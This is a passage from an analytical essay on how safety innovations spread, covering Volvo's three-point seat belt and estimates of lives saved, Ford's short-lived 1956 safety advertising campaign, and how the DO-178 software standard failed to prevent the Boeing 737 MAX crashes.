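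Ten years later Bohlin wrote that the study had, "as far as I understand", been decisive twice: it had helped to keep a shoulder-belt requirement in a new US federal rule, and it had influenced Australia's decision to make people wear belts. Lemelson-MIT goes further, saying the study helped inspire an American law that required three-point belts. The history of the rule doesn't support this. The regulator published the rule in February 1967, and it took effect in January 1968. It required shoulder belts only in cars where a lap belt would not keep people from hitting the frame above the windscreen, and it allowed the lap and shoulder belts to be separate.

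Bohlin's narrower claim may well be true, but it depends on the recollection of the man who designed the belt and wrote the study.

The evidence from Sweden is somewhat better because we can compare the rules with Volvo's design. In 1966 Swedish regulators stopped approving belts whose straps shifted under load, which in practice excluded the Y-shaped belt. They also ruled out the diagonal belt for seats next to a door. Volvo had dropped the diagonal belt for similar reasons in 1959. Starting with the 1969 models, the law required three-point belts in the front seats of new cars. Regulators adopted a standard close to one a company had already worked out, as the third view would predict.

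Swedish customers were buying seat belts before the law required them. By 1962 more than 60 percent of cars in the country had some kind of front belt, usually Vattenfall's diagonal one. Bohlin thought Volvo's decision to make belts standard had encouraged these sales and put pressure on its competitors. Television, the press and motoring organizations were also promoting belts, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand came from Volvo's example.

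### Belts that few people wore

In the United States, about 11 percent of people wore seat belts between 1979 and 1982, more than a decade after the first rule requiring cars to have them. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, according to ABC 17 News. Nearly all the other states followed, but New Hampshire still has no such law for adults. Belt use reached 86 percent in 2012 and 91 percent by about 2020, according to *Traffic Safety*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

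Volvo drivers in Sweden were more willing to wear belts. About 25 to 30 percent of people in the front seats of Volvos wore them in 1965 and 1966, and about 40 percent in 1971 and 1972. In recent Volvo models, belt use was 70 percent just before Sweden made belts compulsory in front seats on 1 January 1975, and it rose to 95 percent that year. In the average Swedish car, it was about 80 percent in 1979.

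Much of the rise in belt use before the law probably came from better equipment. Early belts had to be adjusted by hand, and the straps lay on the floor when not in use. Manufacturers solved this with a reel that lets the strap out when the wearer leans forward, pulls in the slack, and locks in a crash. In Volvo's accident data, the reel raised belt use by about a quarter, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by more than 60 percent. Bohlin gave most of the credit for developing the reel to three Swedish suppliers. Volvo's customers were also unusually likely to wear belts. In 1978 an American survey found that 44.6 percent of Volvo drivers wore them, compared with 18.5 percent of all motorists whose cars had them. People who worried about crashes may well have chosen a Volvo for that reason.

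Estimates of the Swedish law's effect vary widely. An official analysis found that deaths among car occupants fell by about 12 percent, while Volvo calculated that severe and fatal injuries among drivers of its cars fell by 45 percent. The two figures measure different things, and the official one may also look low because many Swedes already wore belts and, as Bohlin pointed out, the country's death rate was already low.

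### How many lives belts have saved

The best American estimates come from Kahane's model, which starts with the number of people who died. If 100 people died wearing three-point belts, and the belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, then 100/0.55, or 182, would have died without them, so the belts saved 82. The model removes the effect of each safety device in this way, from the newest to the oldest, until the car is as dangerous as one from the 1950s. Kahane calls the method "a leap of faith" in one respect, because nobody can identify the 82 survivors. The model also assumes that nothing else would have changed, although without belts the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing.

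By this method, vehicle safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few Americans wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012. Belts of all types saved 329,715 people over the whole period, more than half of the total. The estimate for a given year depends on which other safety devices the imagined car without belts still has. For 2012, Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. NHTSA removes only the belts and leaves airbags and other devices in place, whereas Kahane removes all the devices and divides the total lives saved among them.

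The number of lives saved each year depended heavily on how many people wore their belts. From 1978 to 1983 it stayed between about 4,000 and 4,500, even though a growing share of cars had three-point belts, because fewer people fastened them. It then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, as one state after another required people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 percent of the net benefits of American vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019 to the rules, and the rest to equipment that manufacturers supplied voluntarily. Individual companies may therefore have mattered a good deal, but the voluntary share covers all carmakers together, so it can't show how many of them would have acted without Volvo's example.

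### What Volvo can be credited with

To apply the measure from the opening section, take the United States around 1970, when about 40,000 people a year would have died in cars and light trucks without any safety devices. If everyone had worn a three-point belt, it would have saved about 45 percent of them, or 18,000. Lap belts would have saved 27 percent, or 10,800. The better design was therefore worth about 7,200 lives a year at full use. The effect is 7,200 multiplied by the number of years Volvo gained and the share of people who wore the belt, assuming that every car had one:

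| Years by which Volvo brought the design forward | Lives saved if 11% wear belts | Lives saved if 86% wear belts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Two | about 1,600 | about 12,400 |
| Ten | about 7,900 | about 61,900 |

If Americans would otherwise have had no belts at all, these numbers would be two and a half times as large. Even then, the largest would be about 155,000, less than half of the 329,715 lives Kahane estimates belts saved.

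The low-use column is closer to the truth, because the years Volvo gained came at the beginning, when few people wore belts. If, without Volvo, the American rule on continuous belts had taken effect in 1975 instead of 1973, New York would presumably still have passed its law in 1984, and most drivers would by then have had the same belts. The two-year delay would have caused about 1,600 more deaths. A ten-year delay would have caused more than 7,900, because many cars with separate belts would still have been on the road when belt use began to rise, but the number would probably have been far below 61,900.

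How many years sooner the seat belt arrived because of Volvo depends on which part of the story one credits to the company. For a three-point belt of any kind, two years is a generous estimate, since Klippan applied for its patent first. A belt with a low, fixed buckle might have taken five or ten years longer without Volvo. Bohlin believed that poorer types were still common in Europe between 1968 and 1970, even though his design was available to copy. Another company also seems unlikely to have made belts standard as early as Volvo did, given that carmakers had refused a large customer's request for them a few years before. But Volvo might not have made that decision so early without Vattenfall's engineers and Lindgren's friendship with Engellau, so the power company deserves part of the credit.

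Volvo could have had a much larger effect if its evidence persuaded governments to require belt use sooner. If three-point belts had already been in every car, and the whole rise in American use from 11 to 86 percent had come one year earlier, 18,000 × 0.75, or 13,500, lives would have been saved. That is more than Volvo would have saved by introducing the design ten years earlier while only 11 percent of people wore it. Australian states began to require belt use in 1970, 14 years before New York. If Bohlin was right that his study helped bring about the Australian laws, it may have saved more lives there than the free patent did.

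## Does a costly safety choice survive competition? Ford in 1956

Volvo kept selling cars after it made seat belts standard. Ford, a much larger company, began promoting safety four years before Volvo delivered its first car with Bohlin's belt, but largely stopped within six months. American carmakers concluded that "safety doesn't sell" and repeated it for years.

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, went through the sales figures and found little sign that safety had driven customers away from Ford. The story is therefore weak evidence that incentives decide how safe a technology is.

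### What Ford offered

Alex Haynes, a Ford safety engineer who had come from the aircraft industry, helped start the company's research on crash injuries in 1951. Carmakers had usually equated safety with preventing crashes, which they left to drivers, the police and road builders. Haynes assumed that crashes would continue and asked which parts of the car hurt people. Researchers at Cornell University, who were studying the same question, found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, although many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them. Haynes won the support of Robert McNamara, who ran the company's Ford division and later became US secretary of defense.

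Ford's 1956 models went on sale in September 1955 with a package called Lifeguard Design. Every car had door latches that were less likely to spring open, a steering wheel that gave way slowly when the driver hit it, and a mirror that shed less glass when it broke. Lap belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost extra.

Seat belts cost a carmaker about $5 each, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million. Ford didn't know whether customers wanted them, so it made them optional and supplied them at cost. *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, The Henry Ford museum's note on the sales brochure, lists them as a $9 option. Ronan puts the price of a front-seat pair, with fitting, at about $30.

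Ford therefore avoided what would have been the largest cost of its safety policy. It did raise its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that, about $7.3 million, to promote safety. The case is a better test of whether a company can keep advertising safety than of whether it can keep paying for safety improvements.

Ford also invited competitors to copy the designs. That September it crashed four new cars in front of 150 specialists at a forum in Michigan. Benson Ford, of the founding family, then offered the specifications to any carmaker that wanted them. "This is one kind of competition we want to help out," he said, as quoted in Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*.

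### General Motors and the belt

General Motors (GM), which sold half of the country's new cars, opposed seat belts. Its vice-president for engineering, Charles Chayne, said that they "just define where you will fold under pressure". When Ford offered to pay for more of Cornell's research, the project's director worried that money from a single company would make the results look biased, and asked Chrysler and GM to contribute too. Chrysler agreed at once, but GM refused.

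In 1955 GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired a committee on seat belts for the industry's trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The committee concluded that it would be unethical to recommend belts until someone had shown whether they prevented injuries or caused them. Its evidence included an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage, with window-washers' belts across their stomachs, and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it.

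GM nevertheless began to offer belts by late 1955, probably in response to announcements by both Chrysler and Ford. Chrysler had announced its belts in April, and Ford also announced that year that it would sell them. A carmaker could buy belts from a supplier and quickly add them to its list of options. Ronan credits Ford's advertising for GM's move, but the advertising can't have prompted the decision at GM's Buick division. Ford's campaign began in September, and according to Weingroff, a safety magazine's issue for that month already reported that Buick would offer belts.

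Ford can take even less credit for its rivals' door latches. Kahane reports that safety latches were introduced across the 1955 and 1956 American models, so most of Ford's competitors had too little time to copy a latch it introduced in 1956. The latches appear to have worked. In Cornell's crash data, doors opened in 43 percent of crashes involving pre-1956 models and 28 percent of those involving 1956 to 1961 models.

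In early 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, judged 26 of 39 brands of seat belts unacceptable, including belts sold as options on GM's Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The trade association had earlier helped to stop another body from writing a standard for belts, on the grounds that a standard would be premature.

Ford's rivals also began to talk about safety. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed*, a thesis on car advertising (Gringhuis, 1969), describes a GM series called "The Key to Greater Safety". Chevrolet presented horsepower as a safety feature, claiming that a 225-horsepower engine would carry drivers out ahead "with extra seconds of safety".

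### Did safety sell?

Ford Motor Company's overall share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent, slightly less than the industry's 26.6 percent.

Robert Lacey's history of Ford, which Weingroff quotes, nevertheless calls the campaign "a disaster" and says that Chevrolet widened its sales advantage by nearly 300 percent. That increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the lead is the difference between two large sales figures and can nearly quadruple without either one changing much.

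Ford's own 1966 review of the campaign found that Chevrolet had gained 2.8 percentage points of the market while the Ford make's share hardly changed. Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac, three of GM's more expensive makes, lost 2.7 points between them. Chevrolet's gain therefore seems to have come largely from other GM makes, though net figures can't show which buyers switched. Gringhuis doubts that this makes the campaign a success. Ford competed most directly with Chevrolet, which was similar in price and prestige, and it did lose ground to Chevrolet, but there were reasons for this besides the safety campaign. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and was winning buyers with its new V-8 engine, while Ford's cars looked much as they had in 1955.

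Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence of what customers wanted. Of 1956 Ford buyers, 45 percent ordered padding, and estimates for belts range from 11.2 percent to about 14 percent. Ford boasted that only 4 percent of customers had ordered power steering in its first year and 25 percent an automatic transmission. Both of those options cost far more than belts, so the comparison makes demand for belts look stronger than it was. But Ford also ran short of belts, so some customers probably went without. McNamara told a House subcommittee that the company had needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to selling about 50 a month.

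Ronan estimates that no more than 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars ordered seat belts. If 11.2 percent of the Ford division's 1.47 million customers did, the rate among buyers of other makes was between 3 and 6 percent, so Ford's customers were two to four times as likely to order belts. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* says that Chevrolet also offered belts and a padded dashboard but did little to promote them. Ford's advertising may explain the difference, or people who already wanted belts may have chosen a Ford, in which case Ford gained some sales by offering safety features.

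Surveys suggest that safety attracted buyers to Ford, though they probably exaggerate its appeal. At the Chicago motor show, 31 percent of visitors who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason, compared with 14 percent of people who had bought one. An advertising agency sent John Crawford to a motor show that year to see what interested people. He told Gringhuis in an interview that he watched visitors kick tyres and admire the styling, then heard them tell researchers in white coats that the new safety features mattered most. Both men suspected that the visitors were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

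Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company expected. Fourteen percent of 1.47 million is about 206,000. If they got their figure that way, they assumed nobody who gave safety as the main reason would otherwise have bought a Ford.

The safety advertising clearly didn't drive customers away in large numbers, and it probably attracted some. Gringhuis thinks the same $7.3 million would have sold more cars if Ford had spent it on advertising style and speed, because most buyers cared more about those things. Nobody compared the two approaches at the time, and the sales figures can't show whether this is true, because Ford and Chevrolet differed in too many other ways.

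### Why Ford stopped

Ford stayed close to Chevrolet until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January, Ford's top managers told the publicity staff to say less about safety and more about performance and styling. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford had dropped safety from its advertising.

Ford's executives blamed falling sales. But many of the older ones, and several who had come from GM, had disliked the campaign from the start because they thought any mention of accidents would put people off buying cars. McNamara had persuaded them with Cornell's findings and a warning that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. Chevrolet's lead then seemed to prove his opponents right.

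A more sinister account blames GM. Ronan takes it from Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who attacked the industry's safety record in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Nader writes that in December 1955 a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, telephoned Ford's head of sales to object to the campaign. GM executives also appealed to three senior men at Ford who had once worked for GM, including the chairman, Ernest Breech. They complained that Ford was, in Nader's words, "taking the romance out of cars". GM sold half of all cars, so it had the most to lose if talk of crashes made people less keen to drive.

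Nader gives names and a date, and the call came before Ford changed course, so the story passes a hoop test, which keeps it plausible but does not confirm it. Chevrolet, however, pulled ahead in the same few weeks, so the order of events fits either explanation. Nader was also GM's best-known critic and had sued the company. Ronan cites no record of the call from either firm. GM may well have complained, but it is harder to show that Ford would have continued if GM had not.

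Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts* mentions a third theory, that Ford had more exciting products to promote. This theory fits the restyled 1957 cars better than the spring of 1956, when Ford was still selling the models it had advertised as safe at their launch.

Ford's managers' beliefs about competition probably did more to end the safety campaign than competition itself. Without competition from Chevrolet, Ford would have had less reason to change its advertising, but the sales figures didn't show that safety was the problem. Managers concluded that it was about four months after the launch, and many had expected this before any cars were sold. In the game between two firms, a safeguard is profitable if enough customers move to the firm that has it. Ford's managers guessed that too few would, and then stopped the campaign that might have shown whether they were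 right.

### What lasted

Ford stopped advertising the equipment but kept it. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that the Lifeguard name and features lasted at least through the 1959 models. Ronan writes that Ford added no new safety features in 1957, but Weingroff lists several, including recessed dashboard knobs and stronger door locks. GM's 1957 cars had recessed-hub steering wheels, which Ford had advertised a year earlier, and Chrysler's had energy-absorbing steering wheels. If costs had forced Ford to retreat, it would have had more reason to drop the equipment than the advertisements.

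The industry remembered the campaign as a failure anyway. Weingroff says that people summed it up many times with the line "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". They often paired it with the experience of Nash, a smaller carmaker that put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. But Nash had hardly given safety a fair trial. It advertised the belts as an accessory to its reclining seats, with a billboard showing a grandmotherly woman asleep, and some owners didn't know that their cars had belts. The Henry Ford's *But We Can Do the Next Best Thing* dates the change in attitudes to the 1960s.

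### Did the retreat cost 200,000 lives?

Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety by almost a decade and that the ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. Ronan calculated that figure by taking Ford's estimate that belts in all vehicles would cut annual traffic deaths from 40,000 to 20,000 and multiplying the difference by ten.

This requires everyone to have a belt from the first day and to wear it on every trip. It also requires belts to prevent half of all traffic deaths, including those of pedestrians. Kahane counts 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960. Applying the 27 percent reduction from lap belts in front seats to all of them is crude, but it gives a more realistic starting point:

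| Assumptions | Deaths avoided over ten years |
|---|---|
| Belts halve all traffic deaths, and everyone has and wears one | 200,000 |
| Lap belts prevent 27% of deaths in cars and light trucks, and everyone has and wears one | about 76,000 |
| As above, but belts come only with new vehicles, which replace the old ones evenly over ten years | about 38,000 |
| As above, but only 40% of people with belts wear them, as in Swedish Volvos around 1971 | about 15,000 |
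| As above, but only 11% wear them, as in the United States around 1980 | about 4,200 |

The last row is probably nearest the truth, since laws requiring people to wear belts were still decades away. Even 4,200 assumes that every carmaker would have made belts standard almost immediately if Ford had carried on, though Ford itself hadn't done so at the height of the campaign. The total could have come near 200,000 only if years of advertising had achieved what later took a federal rule and dozens of state laws.

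Ronan also thinks the retreat may have helped bring about federal regulation, which Congress authorized in 1966. McNamara had warned that inaction would lead to it. If a successful campaign would have persuaded Congress to leave safety to the market for longer, Ford's retreat may have prevented some deaths as well as causing some.

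## Can a standards body hold a manufacturer to safety? Aviation software and the 737 MAX

In 1956 Ford could stop promoting seat belts without breaking any rule or standard. Aircraft makers, by contrast, must satisfy a regulator before they can sell an airliner, and for software the regulators rely on a standard from RTCA, a private American body. Aviation is therefore a good test of whether an outside standard can keep a manufacturer's products safe when its managers are in a hurry. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and both Boeing and the American regulator maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

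### How RTCA came to set the rules

RTCA began in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, where airlines, manufacturers and government agencies agreed on standards for aircraft radio. It has no legal power. Volunteer committees write its documents by consensus, and many members work for companies that will have to follow them.

When computers began to take over important jobs in airliners, regulators could not judge the software by their usual method. Regulators expect the worst kinds of failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve or a circuit from how often similar parts have broken. But software doesn't wear out. It fails in situations that its programmers got wrong, and testing it for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Since nobody could measure the failure rate, RTCA wrote rules for how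 companies should develop and check the software.

It published these rules, called DO-178, in 1981 and the current version, DO-178C, in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. They grade software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The grade determines how many objectives the developer must meet, and how many of these somebody other than the author must check:

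| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
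| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become stricter. Suppose a program should push an aircraft's nose down when three conditions all hold: the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level C the tests must run every instruction, and one test with all three conditions true is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not push the nose down. At level A the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three in which a different condition is false each time.

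Regulators gave DO-178 its force. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. Companies that choose DO-178 must follow it in all applicable respects. Nearly all do choose it, because they would otherwise have to persuade the regulator that another method works. Europe's regulator, EASA, has matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The FAA recognized the current version of DO-178 in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), 19 months after RTCA finished it.

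RTCA, a private group, worked out the details and a government agency adopted them, much as with the recombinant DNA guidelines. But if RTCA hadn't existed, much the same people would probably have written a similar document through another organization. Regulators sit on its committees alongside the manufacturers, and a European body, EUROCAE, publishes the same text under its own name.

### The safety record

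Investigators have attributed very few airliner accidents to software that failed to do what its designers had specified. Flying has also become extremely safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by international regulators, put the rate over five years at one fatal airliner crash worldwide per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to DO-178, because there is no comparison group of similar airliners whose software was developed differently. Engines, pilot training and terrain warning devices also improved in the same decades. The low number of coding failures is better evidence than the crash rate, because the standard is meant to prevent those failures. But manufacturers might have been nearly as careful without it, given what a crash costs them.

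Some of the close calls came from flaws in the specification. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched sharply down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its units had sent out brief false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air, and the designers of the flight-control software had not allowed for that pattern.

### Airbus, American Airlines and the simulator

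The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the international review reached similar conclusions about the technical failures.

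In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a completely new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

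That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them. An analyst estimated that year that the re-engined 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

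Airlines also wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the new version after a short course, without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading, which pilots could have compared with the measured one. They objected to the cost and feared that the new reading might lead to simulator training.

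### A function that grew stronger

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing to keep them clear of the ground. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the aircraft that measures the angle of the oncoming air, to detect when the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

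The first version of MCAS was meant for rare, tight turns at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft was turning hard, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's two leading managers approved a version that no longer required the hard turn and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected it and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. Two activations without a correction could push the stabilizer about as far as it would go.

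A few hours after the managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials agreed, unaware that MCAS had become stronger. The House committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. But it found minutes from June 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

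#### The hazard rating

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. FAA guidance allows four seconds for this. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

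The stronger version of MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have let it move 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten would have let it move the full 2.5 degrees. The tests behind the rating simulated the stabilizer's movement but not the false sensor reading that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the reading would set off in a real failure. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what single and multiple failures could do.

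#### Delegated certification

The FAA lets Boeing employees do some of its certification work. These authorized representatives check that a design complies with the rules, and they are supposed to act for the FAA although Boeing pays them. Most regulators delegate in some way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. For the 737 MAX, the FAA had too few experienced engineers, and those it had knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

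In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted them. The House committee found no sign that the FAA heard about these concerns. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it, though no rule required Boeing to disclose the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure".

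*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent audits of AI companies, partly because of the record of companies in other industries "checking their own homework". The 737 MAX case supports this argument, although Boeing's own checkers did find the main fault three years before the first crash. They lacked the independence to get it fixed, or at least to make sure that the FAA knew.

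### Two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. It read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The following day, 29 October, a new crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

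On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. Data from the flight suggest that the pilots used the two switches, couldn't move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying, and turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

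Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design, the badly calibrated sensor and the missing maintenance entry. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report had neglected the crew's performance. Better maintenance and different decisions by the pilots might well have prevented either crash. But both crews had to deal with a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

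### Why the software standard did not prevent the crashes

According to arc42's *DO-178C*, verification under the standard demonstrates that software correctly implements its requirements. The MCAS software met its requirements. On both flights the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, so the software pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified. It would have passed all four of the level A tests described earlier, because none of them checks whether the sensor's reading is correct. A higher grade would mostly have added more checks that the software met the same faulty requirement.

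If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it would have had to use both sensors or find some other protection, because the FAA's rules do not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe. But the rating comes from an assessment of the whole system, and DO-178 takes that rating as given.

Another private body, SAE International, has a standard for that earlier stage, ARP4754A, which covers whether the requirements are correct. Boeing had chosen to follow it for the 737 MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, did not consistently update its hazard assessments as the design changed, and could have applied ARP4754A more robustly. So the industry had a standard that addressed the fault, but neither SAE nor RTCA sends anyone to check how well a manufacturer follows its documents, whereas the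 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends its own teams into power plants.

The FAA's rules for modified aircraft left another gap. Because the 737 MAX was a version of an approved design, the FAA examined what Boeing had changed and whatever the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the older 737, and MCAS had no effect on them. The rules didn't cover the danger that a faulty sensor could affect MCAS.

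### Competition or Boeing's own choices

The House committee's evidence supports two readings. The first is that competition overrode safety, and any company in Boeing's position would have done much the same. This reading explains the first part of the story well. Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft after losing American's exclusive business, and an airline wrote the price of simulator training into a contract.

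Competition is a poorer explanation for the single sensor. The aircraft already had a second one, and the version of MCAS that Boeing had designed for a military tanker used two. Comparing the sensors would have cost little in parts, though it would have needed more software and might have required an extra warning for pilots to learn, which could have threatened the aim of avoiding simulator training. Airbus's orders also didn't prevent Boeing from repeating its failure analysis after March 2016 or telling the FAA about the ten-second test.

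These decisions were also bad for business. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Risking that loss to save $400 million with Southwest made financial sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 2 percent. Other airlines valued the short course too, so the true threshold is higher, but Boeing's managers don't seem to have made any such calculation. The chief engineer who approved the stronger MCAS told investigators that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Competition may have discouraged such questions, but even a manager who cared only about profit would have had reason to ask them.

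The second reading is that Boeing's management was to blame, and people who hold it often point to the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, about six times the estimated extra cost of a new aircraft over a 737 with new engines. Boeing could have afforded the new aircraft, though it might have lost many customers who didn't want to wait for it.

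Much of the evidence about Boeing's culture comes from current and former employees who contacted the committee because they were dismayed, so they may not be typical. The merger also can't explain all of Boeing's safety problems, because two 737s crashed before it, in 1991 and 1994. Investigators blamed a rudder valve that could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way.

It is hard to say whether a rival would have chosen better, because Boeing had only one real rival, Airbus. Airbus's flight-control computers normally compare three angle-of-attack sensors, yet false data still made the Qantas A330 pitch down. Its pilots regained control and nobody died. The A320 was also easier to modify into the A320neo, with more room under its wings and computerized flight controls throughout, so Airbus never faced quite the same choice.

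On balance, competition probably explains why Boeing modified an old aircraft and why it was under pressure to finish quickly and cheaply. Boeing's own decisions explain most of what made the 737 MAX deadly. If so, a single organization greatly reduced safety, even in an industry with strict rules and detailed standards.

### Law and oversight since 2019

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading, and pilots must train in a simulator. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

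Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and their managers may not interfere with that work. Before delegating decisions about a critical feature, the agency must check what the manufacturer assumes about pilots' reactions.

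Some changes took much longer. In 2001 an advisory group recommended that the FAA revise its rules on system safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later urged the FAA to speed up that revision, and the FAA issued the revised rule in August 2024. DO-178C is still the current software standard, which is unsurprising because the fault was not in the standard.

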